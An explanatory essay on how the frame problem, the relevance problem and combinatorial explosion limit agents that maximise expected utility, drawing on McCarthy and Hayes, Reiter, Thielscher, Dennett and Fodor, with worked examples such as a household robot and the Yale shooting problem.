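# The frame problem and combinatorial explosion as limits on utility-maximising agents

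## What does a utility-maximising agent have to compute?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm or a robot. Its utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to the theory, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

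An agent that tried to do this literally would run into two difficulties, the frame problem and combinatorial explosion. The frame problem began with AI researchers who wanted to state in logic what an action changes without also stating everything it leaves unchanged. Philosophers later broadened it into the question of how an agent finds the facts relevant to its decision without examining all the others. Combinatorial explosion is the exponential growth in the number of situations and plans as a problem gains facts or steps.

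### The rule and its four jobs

In the notation of Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, the agent should choose the action a that maximises

E[U|a] = Σₛ P(s|a) U(s)

where P(s|a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome s, U(s) is the utility of that outcome, and the sum runs over all the outcomes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* applies the rule to a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella she stays dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Without it she either gets wet (utility 0) or stays dry and unencumbered (utility 10). Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

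The arithmetic is easy because somebody has already chosen which two actions and three outcomes to distinguish, supplied the figure of 0.6, applied the knowledge that umbrellas keep people dry, and assigned numbers to being wet and being encumbered. The walker only has to see that 5 is more than 4. An agent on its own has to list the actions and outcomes, predict which outcomes each action leads to, evaluate each outcome, and find the maximum.

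Listing the possible actions and outcomes is the task that textbook examples obscure most. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon distinguished the actions objectively open to an agent from the perhaps much smaller set the agent considers. He also observed that the classical rules leave no room for "unanticipated consequences", since an outcome missing from the list cannot have a probability or a utility.

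Classical decision theorists assume that the agent knows P(s|a), the probability of outcome s given action a. In *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, the philosopher John Pollock (2003) described what computing it would involve. The agent imagines the world in its present state, inserts the action, and carries the changes forward in time. But the agent is usually unsure of the present state. So for every complete state the world might now be in, it must multiply the probability of that state by the probability that the action leads from there to the outcome, and then add up the products. Pollock called performing this sum in full "formidable". He proposed dropping every feature of the present that makes no difference to the outcome's probability, which works if the agent can tell with little computation which features those are.

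To evaluate its actions, the agent needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, not just how they rank, for every outcome that any of its actions might produce. Suppose the walker's utilities for being wet, encumbered and free are 2, 4 and 8 instead of 0, 5 and 10. The ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker should now leave it.

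Finally, the agent has to find the option with the highest expected utility. If nothing is known about how the options relate to one another, the obvious procedure is to evaluate them one after another and keep the best so far. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) use this procedure as their starting point in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. With N options it takes N evaluations. Parallel processors can shorten the wait but do not reduce the number of evaluations, because the agent cannot tell that an option is the best, rather than just good enough, without comparing it with all the others. Ortega and Braun point out that the principle of maximum expected utility leaves out the resources needed to find the best action.

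### What the representation theorems establish

If the rule is so demanding, why do so many people treat it as the definition of rationality? Much of the answer lies in a family of results called representation theorems. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best known in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are prospects that yield various prizes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives four axioms:

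- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this remains so when the agent faces the same added chance of some third prize in both cases.

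An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature scales. If someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as holiday destinations, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

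The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent who violates them can be exploited. *Rational Decisions*, a set of Berkeley lecture slides by Russell and Song, gives the standard example of an agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The agent will pay a cent for each swap, and after three swaps it will hold what it started with and be three cents poorer. The axioms are still controversial. The economist Maurice Allais devised two pairs of lotteries and asked people to choose one from each pair. Many people make choices that together violate the independence axiom, and see nothing wrong with them on reflection.

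Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage removed that assumption in 1954. In his framework an act is any assignment of outcomes to states of the world, and he derived both a utility function and a unique set of probabilities from an agent's preferences among acts. For example, if someone would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, Savage infers that they think heads more likely. This requires the agent to have a very large set of preferences. In the umbrella example, assigning three outcomes to two states gives nine acts, of which the walker can perform two. Three of the other seven leave her wet in dry weather. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luce and Suppes found this implausible because Savage's agent must have preferences about an act that yields bliss for everyone even in the state where a meteor has wiped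 out the human race.

Both theorems describe the pattern of an agent's preferences and leave open how the agent arrives at them. Milton Friedman and Savage argued in 1948, in a passage that Starmer (2004) quotes at length in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, that people choose "as if they calculated and compared expected utilities", and that whether they really calculate does not matter so long as the predictions are correct. In Russell and Song's example, a machine plays tic-tac-toe from a table that lists the right move for every position. The table contains no utilities or probabilities, yet the machine is a perfect maximiser. Several philosophers go further and deny that an agent has a utility function just because its preferences can be described by one, since the same preferences also fit a description on which the agent fails to maximise and has incoherent degrees of belief. Simon found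 "a complete lack of evidence" that people do, or even can, perform expected-utility calculations in choices of any complexity.

So an agent can satisfy the axioms without doing any of the four jobs, and showing that the sum is too long to add up does not by itself show that no agent maximises expected utility. This reply is limited, however, because the tic-tac-toe table works only if a person or a learning process has already found the right moves and the game is small enough for the table to fit in memory. Once a designer fixes a utility function in advance and wants a machine whose actions maximise it, finding the best action in each situation is a well-defined problem. If no fast program can solve that problem in every case, then no fast program can solve it by habit or rule of thumb either, whatever it represents internally.

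### Three senses of "cannot be computed"

The claim that an agent cannot compute the best action could mean three different things, and they call for very different evidence.

Saying that an agent cannot compute the best action could mean that no program can, however long it runs. A function is computable if some program that always halts gives the right value for every input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that some well-defined functions are not computable. His example was whether a given program will ever stop. An agent whose utility depended on installing only software that never gets stuck would, in general, need to know this.

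A weaker claim is that programs exist but all of them become hopelessly slow as problems get larger. Here the usual dividing line is between polynomial and exponential growth. Polynomial growth means that the running time rises no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of the problem's description. Exponential growth means that it rises like 2ⁿ, so that each extra unit of length doubles the work. At n = 30, n² is 900 and 2ⁿ is about a billion; at n = 60, n² is 3,600 and 2ⁿ is about a billion billion. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some program solves it in polynomial time, and they sort yes/no problems into classes:

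- P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME contains the problems that a program can solve in exponential time.

Each class includes the ones above it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a polynomial-time program can translate any other problem in the class into it, which makes it as hard as any problem in the class. EXPTIME-complete problems have been proved to have no polynomial-time solution. Most computer scientists believe the same of NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems, but nobody has proved it. All these results describe how the work required for the hardest instances of a problem grows as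 their size increases without limit, so they do not determine how long any one instance takes.

The weakest claim is that a particular machine cannot compute the best action in the time available. Chess on an ordinary board is finite, so a program could in principle play it perfectly. But Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, and a machine that examined a billion of them every second would need some 32 million years. A faster machine, a cleverer program or a longer deadline can make this kind of claim false. Whether a program finishes in time is also a different question from whether it is tractable, in the sense of running in polynomial time. A program that takes n²⁰ steps is polynomial but too slow to be useful, since it needs 10²⁰ steps at n = 10, where an exponential program that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 1,024.

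### Choices over time, and a household robot

The walker makes only one choice, but most agents act repeatedly. The standard model for repeated choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, each a complete description of the world as the agent's model divides it up; a set of actions; the probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action; and a reward for each step. The next state depends only on the present state and action, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The agent looks for a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. The utility of a whole history is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. The expected-utility rule has the same form as before, with a policy in place of the action a and a history in place of the outcome s.

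In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent sees only signals of the state, such as sensor readings. It must keep a probability for every state and revise these probabilities after each signal, and its policy must give an action for every history of signals it might receive. Ortega and colleagues note that there are efficient algorithms for finding the best policy in a known MDP, but none for finding the exact best policy in a POMDP.

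Suppose a household robot's world consists of 40 yes/no facts, such as whether the kitchen door is open, whether the blue cup is in the cupboard and whether the cat is in the hall. A state is one complete set of answers. The robot has 10 actions, and each normally changes two facts. Moving the blue cup from the cupboard to the table, for example, changes whether it is in the cupboard and whether it is on the table. Everything else stays the same unless the cup catches on the tablecloth. If the robot's sensors report all 40 facts, its problem is an MDP. If it cannot see the hall from the kitchen, its problem is a POMDP, and it has to guess whether the cat is there.

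The frame problem affects listing and predicting, because the robot must know which facts to include among the 40 and which facts moving the cup doesn't change. Combinatorial explosion mainly affects evaluating and maximising, though it also lengthens sums like Pollock's. Each added fact multiplies the states that need a utility, and each added step multiplies the plans the robot has to compare.

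## What was the frame problem in logic, and how was it solved?

To predict the outcome of an action, an agent has to know what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes, which turned out to be surprisingly hard to write down. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving that a strategy achieves its goal. They wrote the proofs in a notation called the situation calculus. A situation is the state of the whole world at an instant. A fluent is anything whose value can differ between situations, such as whether a safe is open. The expression result(p, σ, s) stands for the situation that results when person p carries out action σ in situation s. One of their axioms is that if p is at a safe in situation s and has a key that fits it, the safe is open in the situation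 that results when p uses the key.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* shows what goes wrong with two axioms of this kind:

- If someone paints object x in colour c, then x has colour c afterwards.
- If someone moves object x to place p, then x is at p afterwards.

Suppose object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. It should now be blue and in the garden, but only its position follows from the two axioms describing the effects of painting and moving. A conclusion follows logically only if it is true in every case that fits the axioms, and a world where objects turn green whenever anyone moves them fits both axioms.

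The obvious fix is to add frame axioms, which state what an action does not change. For example, one axiom could state that moving an object does not change its colour, and another that painting it does not change its position. When McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that a person can start a conversation by looking up a number and dialling it, the proof failed until they added the frame axiom that someone who has a telephone still has it after consulting the phone book.

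The problem is the number of frame axioms. The household robot has 10 actions and 40 facts, which makes 400 pairs of an action and a fact. Each action changes two facts, so 20 pairs are effects and the other 380 are non-effects that someone has to state. For yes/no facts, each non-effect usually takes two axioms, one for a true fact staying true and one for a false fact staying false, for a total of 760. With 1,000 actions and 100,000 facts, there would be nearly 100 million non-effects.

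### Assuming that nothing else changes

McCarthy and Hayes suggested describing an action by the fluents it changes and presuming that all others stay the same. STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, worked this way. It kept a list of the facts that were currently true, and each action came with facts to delete and facts to add. When the robot moves the blue cup, the program deletes "the cup is in the cupboard", adds "the cup is on the table" and leaves the rest unchanged. The AI researcher Drew McDermott later called this the "sleeping dog" strategy.

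STRIPS works well if the agent knows everything relevant about the current state. But agents mostly have to act on partial information, as Thielscher (1999) points out in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*. In a STRIPS list a missing fact counts as false, so the robot can't record that it doesn't know whether the cat is in the hall.

Logicians wanted the logic itself to include a rule that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because adding a premise to a classical argument never removes a conclusion. If the premises imply that an object keeps its colour when a robot moves it, they still imply this after we add the premise that the robot moved it into a pot of paint.

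Around 1980 researchers developed logics in which new information can overturn old conclusions. Raymond Reiter proposed default rules, including a "frame default" by which a reasoner concludes that a fact still holds after an action if it held before and assuming that it still holds creates no contradiction. McCarthy proposed circumscription. An axiom might be that a fact persists unless something abnormal happens to it, and the reasoner considers only those models (possible histories that satisfy all the axioms) whose set of abnormalities could not be made any smaller.

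Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, complained that hardly anyone had applied these logics to practical problems to see whether they gave the expected results. Their own test became known as the Yale shooting problem. In the version that Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, recounts, a man named Fred is alive and a gun is unloaded. Somebody loads the gun, waits, and shoots at Fred. The axioms are that loading the gun makes it loaded and that shooting a loaded gun at Fred kills him. Fred should die, but there are two minimal models:

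| | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | gun unloaded, Fred alive | gun unloaded, Fred alive |
| After loading | gun loaded, Fred alive | gun loaded, Fred alive |
| After waiting | gun loaded, Fred alive | gun unloaded, Fred alive |
| After shooting | gun loaded, Fred dead | gun unloaded, Fred alive |

In the unintended model, the gun inexplicably becomes unloaded during the wait. This abnormal change prevents another, Fred's death. Neither model's set of changes contains the other's, so both are allowed under circumscription, and it doesn't follow that Fred dies. Choosing the model with fewer changes doesn't help, because if firing also empties the gun, the intended model has three changes and the unintended one has only two.

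### One axiom for each fact

Some researchers, including Schubert (1990) in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, responded by going back to classical logic and finding ways to derive non-changes without default rules. The idea is to list everything that could explain a change. If entering is the only way to come to be in a room, then anyone who is there now but was not before must have entered.

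Reiter turned this idea into a general recipe in 1991. For each fact F he wrote one successor-state axiom:

F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ [F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)]

Here do(a, s) is the situation after action a in situation s, γ⁺ lists all the circumstances in which an action makes F true, and γ⁻ lists all those in which an action makes F false. So F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false. For the robot's cup the axiom might be:

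OnTable(do(a, s)) ≡ [a = PutOnTable] ∨ [OnTable(s) ∧ a ≠ TakeFromTable]

If the robot opens a door instead, the axiom reduces to OnTable(do(a, s)) ≡ OnTable(s), so no frame axiom is needed to infer that the cup stays where it was.

The robot needs 40 of these axioms, one per fact. The saving comes from the variable a, which ranges over all the actions. Boutilier and Goldszmidt observe in *The Frame Problem and Bayesian Network Action Representations* that writing a separate axiom for each fact and each action would only halve the number of explicit frame axioms. The axioms are also short, because each one mentions only the actions that affect its fact. With 20 effects in all, the whole set contains 20 such mentions.

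The Yale shooting problem disappears too. The gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading it, or if it was already loaded and the action was not one that unloads it. Waiting does not unload the gun, so it is still loaded when the shooter fires, and Fred's death follows by ordinary deduction.

### Carrying facts forward

Successor-state axioms are short, but reasoning with them can still take a lot of computation. Thielscher therefore distinguishes the representational frame problem, which is how much someone has to write down, from the inferential frame problem, which is how much a program has to compute to find out what has not changed.

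His example is a murder mystery. A nephew pours milk into his aunt's unpoisoned tea, and she drinks it and dies of poisoning. To work out what the drink did to her, a program first has to establish that she was still alive after he poured the milk, which takes one application of the successor-state axiom for being alive. Every other fact the program needs later also takes one application for each action in between. To work out all 40 facts at the end of a ten-step plan, the robot has to apply axioms 400 times, although the plan makes at most 20 changes to them.

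Thielscher's solution, the fluent calculus, treats a whole state as a single expression in which the symbol ∘ joins the facts. The state at the start of the mystery is

Alive(Nephew) ∘ Alive(Aunt) ∘ z

where z stands for whatever else is true, except that it does not include Poisoned(Tea). If the milk is poisoned, the effect of pouring it is

State(after) = State(before) ∘ Poisoned(Tea)

Substituting the first expression into the second carries both people's survival, and everything in z, into the new situation in one step. Unlike a STRIPS list, z can also stand for things the program does not know. Drinking poisoned tea then removes Alive(Aunt) from the expression. The aunt would still be alive if the milk had been harmless, so the milk must have killed her.

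The drawback is that an action with conditional effects needs an axiom for each combination of effects it might have. Two such effects can require four axioms, and twenty can require about a million. Thielscher considers this acceptable because most actions have few effects compared with the number of facts, which seems right for cups and doors. His argument is less convincing for a bomb that destroys everything nearby, because the axiom can then define the change only indirectly, and the program has to go back to working out the consequences fact by fact.

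### The return of the frame default

Reiter's frame default, proposed in 1980, had fallen out of favour by 1987. According to Lifschitz, nobody had by then used it to describe a specific domain, and people generally took the Yale shooting problem as evidence against it. But Hanks and McDermott had restated the problem with a different default, that nothing is abnormal, so they had not tested Reiter's.

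Also in 1987, researchers noticed that the programming language Prolog already contained something like Reiter's defaults. Prolog treats a statement as false if it tries to prove the statement and fails. This led to answer-set programming, in which the frame default becomes an ordinary line of code:

In₁(x) ← In₀(x), not ¬In₁(x)

Person x is in the room afterwards if x was there before and the program cannot derive that x is not there afterwards. Given that Alice is in the room and Bob enters, the program concludes that both are now there.

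The frame default would not have solved the Yale shooting problem by itself. Suppose the effect of shooting is written as an ordinary logical implication that if the gun is loaded, Fred dies. Implications also work backwards, so a reasoner that assumes by default that Fred survives can infer that the gun was not loaded, which brings back the unintended model. Answer-set programs express the effects of actions as one-way rules from causes to effects. The program therefore cannot infer from Fred's survival that the gun was empty, and only the intended model remains.

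By 2001 the frame default was part of the RCS Advisor, a program that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre after several parts of its control system had failed. The program's designers preferred the frame default to a list of explanations for each change because flipping a switch in the shuttle had many indirect effects.

### Indirect effects and endless exceptions

Working out an action's indirect effects is called the ramification problem. If a robot moves a briefcase, the papers inside move too. Boutilier and Goldszmidt want to state this once, as a general law about briefcases and their contents, rather than separately for each way of carrying, dropping or throwing one. But such a law conflicts with the presumption that the papers stay where they were. In Thielscher's version of the Yale example, the victim is a turkey, and one law is that nothing dead is walking. The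 direct effect of shooting the turkey is that it dies, and a separate causal rule then makes it stop walking. The program applies such rules one after another until the state satisfies all the laws.

The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs in order to work. McCarthy's example is crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other, and one can always think of another requirement. He and Hayes had already met the same difficulty in their telephone example, where the call fails if the page is torn out of the phone book, if someone has inked out the number, or if the person at the other end is suddenly incapacitated. They called it impractical to exclude every such difficulty separately, and tentatively suggested an operator meaning "normally".

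Successor-state axioms do not remove this problem. Reiter's γ⁺ is supposed to list all the conditions under which an action succeeds, so someone has to decide where the list stops.

### Persistence with probabilities

An agent that maximises expected utility needs probabilities for the results of its actions. Forty yes/no facts give about a trillion complete states, so a table with a probability for every pair of states would be too large to use. A dynamic Bayesian network is much smaller, with one variable for each fact before the action and another for each fact afterwards. Arrows show which variables influence which, and each variable has a small table of probabilities that depend only on the variables with arrows into it.

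Boutilier and Goldszmidt show that this does not dispose of the frame problem, even though a missing arrow already means that one fact does not influence another. Suppose a robot may drop an object. Whether the object is broken afterwards depends on whether it was already broken, whether the robot was holding it and whether it is fragile, which gives a table with eight rows. Only the two rows where the robot was holding something fragile describe the effect of dropping it. The other six record that a broken object stays broken and an intact one stays intact. Even a fact that has nothing to do with dropping things, such as whether the robot has glue, needs an arrow from its old value to its new one, and its probability of being true afterwards must be set to 1 if it was true before and 0 if it was false.

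They proposed that the designer enter only the real effects and let a program fill in the rest. To cover several actions compactly, they replaced each table with a branching diagram, with branches for the actions that affect the fact and a single "else" branch for all the others. For actions with simple conditions, the result is the same size as Reiter's axioms.

Uncertain effects add a complication because they can be correlated. If the cup catches on the tablecloth as the robot moves it, a plate and a glass might either both fall or both stay put. A model that gives each fact an independent probability of changing wrongly allows the plate to fall alone. Boutilier and Friedman, in *Nondeterministic Actions and the Frame Problem*, concluded that correlated effects require giving up some of the main intuitions behind Reiter's solution. A network can represent the correlation with an arrow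 between the plate's state and the glass's state after the action.

In *Decision Theory, the Situation Calculus, and Conditional Plans*, Poole (1998) combined what is essentially Reiter's solution with a full calculation of expected utility. When his robot tries to pick up a key beside it, it succeeds with probability 0.88. Once it has the key, it keeps it through each later action with probability 0.95, so it still has the key after ten actions about 60% of the time. These probabilities also offer a way around the qualification problem, because the remaining 12% can cover every way of failing to pick up a key without anyone listing them. McCarthy and Hayes had objected that the information needed to assign such probabilities is not ordinarily available. Poole's method needs that information, but estimating one failure rate is at least a finite task.

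Poole's robot has to choose a route to a laboratory. It gains 1,000 for getting in, loses 1,000 if it falls down the stairs, and keeps whatever is left of its initial 200 units of resources. Suppose the door is unlocked and entering always works, using 10 units. From one room, the direct route to the door uses 50 units and carries a 10% risk of falling. The long route uses 70 and is safe. The direct route has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1,140 + 0.1 × (−850) = 941, and the long route has 1,120, so the robot should take the long route. Both figures depend on the frame axioms, since the robot has to predict that the door will still be unlocked when it arrives.

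Poole's method makes it possible to write the decision problem down compactly. Finding the best of all the robot's possible plans is another matter.

### What the solution takes for granted

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the logical frame problem as "more-or-less solved", which seems fair for an agent with a given list of facts and actions. The designer no longer has to write out the 380 non-effects. But every solution assumes that the designer has listed all the relevant effects, and Thielscher calls this assumption fundamental to any attempt on the problem. None of the robot's ten actions moves the cat. Under the successor-state axiom for the cat, it is therefore in the hall after an action if and only if it was there before, so the robot will expect it to stay there for ever. The designer could add a probability that the cat wanders off, but only after recognising that possibility.

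The solutions also assume a suitable vocabulary. Moving a cup changes two of the robot's 40 facts because the designer chose facts like "the cup is on the table". If the list instead gave the cup's distance from every other object in the house, moving it would change nearly everything on the list. If the cup holds a spoon but the list omits the spoon's location, no axiom will predict that the spoon moves too. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor asked how an agent could pick out the facts that matter without a designer choosing them first.

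## Why is it still hard to know what is relevant?

*Cognitive Wheels* (Dennett, 1984) introduced the relevance problem with a story about three robots. Each has to rescue its spare battery from a room where a time bomb is about to go off. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon.

R1 works out that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring the battery out, and pulls the wagon out at once. It knows that the bomb is on the wagon, but has not worked out that the bomb will come too. Its designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before acting. The bomb explodes when R1D1 has proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls and is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn. The next model, R2D1, has a method for telling relevant implications from irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant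 implications to a list of things to ignore, when the bomb explodes.

R1 missed a side effect, an error its designers could have prevented with a general law that whatever is on a wagon moves with it. R1D1 ran out of time because any plan has endless implications and logic does not rank them by importance. R2D1's filter did not reduce its work, because the robot had to derive and inspect each implication before labelling it irrelevant. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky on the same problem. In classical logic, adding an axiom never removes a conclusion, so a system with axioms about relevance still proves all the unwanted theorems, and then proves that they are irrelevant.

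Better predictions would not have helped. Dennett supposed that R1D1 knew the exact probability of every effect of its actions, such as 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise, 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. R1D1 would still have to find the fact about the bomb among all the others. Suppose saving the battery has a utility of 100 and being blown up a utility of −1,000. The expected utility of pulling out the wagon is then 0.003 × 100 + 0.997 × (−1,000), or about −997, and the elephants and the noisy wheels do not affect it.

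For an agent that maximises expected utility, a fact is relevant if taking it into account changes which action is best. But an agent that applied this definition directly would repeat R2D1's mistake, because it would have to calculate expected utilities with and without each fact. It needs some sign of relevance that takes less computation to check.

### Fodor's argument

Jerry Fodor concluded that classical computation cannot explain how people judge relevance. His argument begins with a contrast between perception and thought. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, described perceptual systems as encapsulated, meaning that they can use only a limited store of information. If a trusted friend jabs a finger towards your eyes, you blink, however sure you are that the friend would never hurt you. Encapsulated systems hardly have a relevance problem, because they cannot consult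 most of what the agent knows. Fodor thought that higher thought processes were unencapsulated and resembled scientific discovery, where useful evidence can come from anywhere. The rest of the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any belief may bear on any other, given suitable background beliefs. Fodor called this isotropy.
2. Some judgements depend on the belief system as a whole. Which of two explanations is simpler, for example, depends on what else the agent believes.
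3. Classical computation works on local properties of representations. Ludwig and Schneider (2008) define these as properties that a representation has in itself, apart from its relations to anything else.
4. Relevance is not a local property. "The cat is in the hall" matters to a robot carrying soup through the hall and not to one washing up, but the symbols are the same in both cases.
5. So a classical computer could judge relevance reliably only by examining, in the limit, everything it believes, which would take far too long.

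If any belief might matter, a robot can never be sure that it has considered everything important and can safely act. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

Isotropy also multiplies the number of things to check, because facts can be relevant together when none of them is relevant alone. Suppose it is Thursday, and the owner's grandson visits on Thursdays and pulls things off tables. Together, these facts give the household robot a reason to put the blue cup on a high shelf. Testing the robot's 40 facts one at a time takes 40 checks. Testing them in pairs takes 780, and testing every combination takes about a trillion.

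The last step of Fodor's argument is its weakest. A program can work out a property of a whole collection through many small local operations. It can find the longest sentence in a book by comparing each sentence with the longest so far, although nothing in a sentence's own form shows that it is the longest, and this takes time proportional to the length of the book. So relevance could depend on the whole belief system and still be tractable. To rule this out, Fodor would have to prove that no shortcut avoids testing all the combinations, and he does not.

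Fodor may also have overestimated everyday reasoning. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, argue that people consider some of the relevant evidence available to them but never all of it. In their example, someone decides to cook osso bucco for Granny, remembering that she likes Italian food and is tired of kedgeree. The decision is reasonable even if the cook has forgotten her remark that one can't get good veal any more. Pinker (2005), in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, objects that Fodor measured everyday common sense against what the scientific community has achieved over millennia.

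### Sleeping dogs and fridgeons

The "sleeping dog" strategy of STRIPS avoids most of the checking because the program never examines the facts it leaves unchanged. The household robot makes two changes for a typical action, whether its list contains 40 facts or 40 million. This would have saved R1D1 from thinking about the walls. But R1 had already done something similar when it updated the battery's location and not the bomb's.

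Fodor objected that the strategy also depends on having the right vocabulary. He defined a fridgeon as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. Switching the fridge off then changes a fact about every particle in the universe, so it is no longer obvious that most actions leave most things unchanged. Patrick Hayes, who had coined the term "frame problem" with McCarthy, replied that Fodor didn't know what the frame problem was.

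Fridgeons are not a serious difficulty for programmers. The program can store one fact about the fridge and work out whether something is a fridgeon only if somebody asks. But Fodor wanted to know what principle excludes such concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a word that applies to green things before a certain time and to blue things afterwards. Every green emerald examined before that time is also grue, so the puzzle is why we should expect emeralds to be green afterwards rather than blue.

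Sperber and Wilson answer that nothing further follows from learning that a particle is a fridgeon. If you learn that some food is refrigerated, by contrast, you can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and you can draw more conclusions from that. This is a good reason to ignore fridgeons, but it doesn't tell a designer how to find the useful concepts.

### Access without inspection

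Another reply to Fodor is that a process can have access to everything without examining everything. A search engine keeps a list, for each word, of the pages that contain it. When someone searches for "banana" and "mandolin", it only has to find the pages on both lists instead of reading billions of pages. A robot could index its beliefs in the same way. If R1 had looked up "wagon" before pulling it, it would have found the bomb among perhaps a few dozen facts.

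Murray Shanahan, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, agrees that a process need not be encapsulated to be fast. But he thinks the real difficulty is how an agent would work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant to its task. R1 is about to move the wagon, so the wagon is an obvious thing to look up. But if somebody has wired the bomb to the light switch, R1 needs to look up the light switch, and it may have no reason to think of that. It could look up everything mentioned in the facts it has found, then everything mentioned in the new facts, and so on. But if each fact leads to ten new ones, the sixth round will produce a million new facts.

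The search-engine reply refutes the claim that a system with access to all its beliefs must be slow, but it does not explain how the system chooses its queries.

### Dreyfus's regress

We could give the robot rules for choosing which effects of an action are relevant, but these rules have to depend on the context. If a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea, the relevant effect is that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the relevant effect is that it can now reach the shelf underneath.

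The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that using context to decide what is relevant leads to a regress, since the robot also has to recognise which context it is in. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, quotes his example of a program that looks for eyes in a picture. To recognise two dots as eyes, the program must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must pick out features such as hair from the shadows and highlights, and those features are relevant only in some broader context, such as a domestic scene. It has to recognise that scene by its relevant features too. Wheeler adds that storing rules of thumb for each context doesn't solve the problem, because the system then has to decide which rule is relevant.

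But the regress arises only if the system must apply one rule to choose another, and at some point it can just react. McCarthy (1985), in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, makes this point about a dialogue in which a tortoise keeps asking Achilles to justify his use of a rule of logic, then to justify the justification. McCarthy thought Achilles should have answered that he uses the rule because he is built that way. Similarly, a designer can build a robot so that a ticking noise brings up its beliefs about bombs, without the robot first deciding that ticking is relevant.

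Built-in reactions stop the regress, but they may be the wrong ones. Wheeler doubts that restrictions that apply in every context will reliably separate the relevant from the irrelevant. He argues that most AI researchers have avoided the problem by working in artificial worlds where they could list every context in advance.

Dennett had a similar worry about programs that rely on stereotypes, which Minsky called frames and the AI researcher Roger Schank called scripts. A program with a restaurant script assumes there will be a menu and pays attention if there isn't. Such programs do well while the world fits their stereotypes, but when it doesn't, they typically cannot recover gracefully, and a designer has to provide for the new case.

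### Do people solve the problem?

Part of the disagreement is about what would count as a solution. The philosopher Clark Glymour thought that there was no single frame problem, only many instances of the question of which information, out of a large stock, a task requires. An agent has to limit how much information it considers, and most of that information has to be relevant. Limiting the amount is easy by itself. A robot that only ever looks at the first ten facts on its list will decide quickly, but its decisions will be bad.

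Richard Samuels, another philosopher, argued that heuristics can do much better than this. They often pick out a good part of the relevant information, and he saw no reason to demand that they always succeed, since people do not either. Dennett also emphasised how often people go wrong. They plan how to move a piano, for example, and then meet an obstacle they could easily have foreseen. He suggested that people avoid worse trouble partly by remembering other people's mistakes and by checking their progress often.

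People do not seem to solve the problem, if solving it means never missing anything relevant. If so, Fodor's argument loses much of its force, because we no longer need to explain how people could survey all their beliefs. However, people do far better than chance, and calling their methods heuristics does not explain why. This is probably in large part because their memories are already well organised when a question comes up, so useful facts are easy to reach. In most programs, the programmers have done this organising by deciding in advance which information goes with which task.

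A theory of relevance should explain how an agent could work out for itself what is relevant. McCarthy asked theorists to say whether they were proposing a working mechanism or only listing features they hoped one would have. One test is whether somebody could write a program that follows the proposal and measure how much computation it uses.

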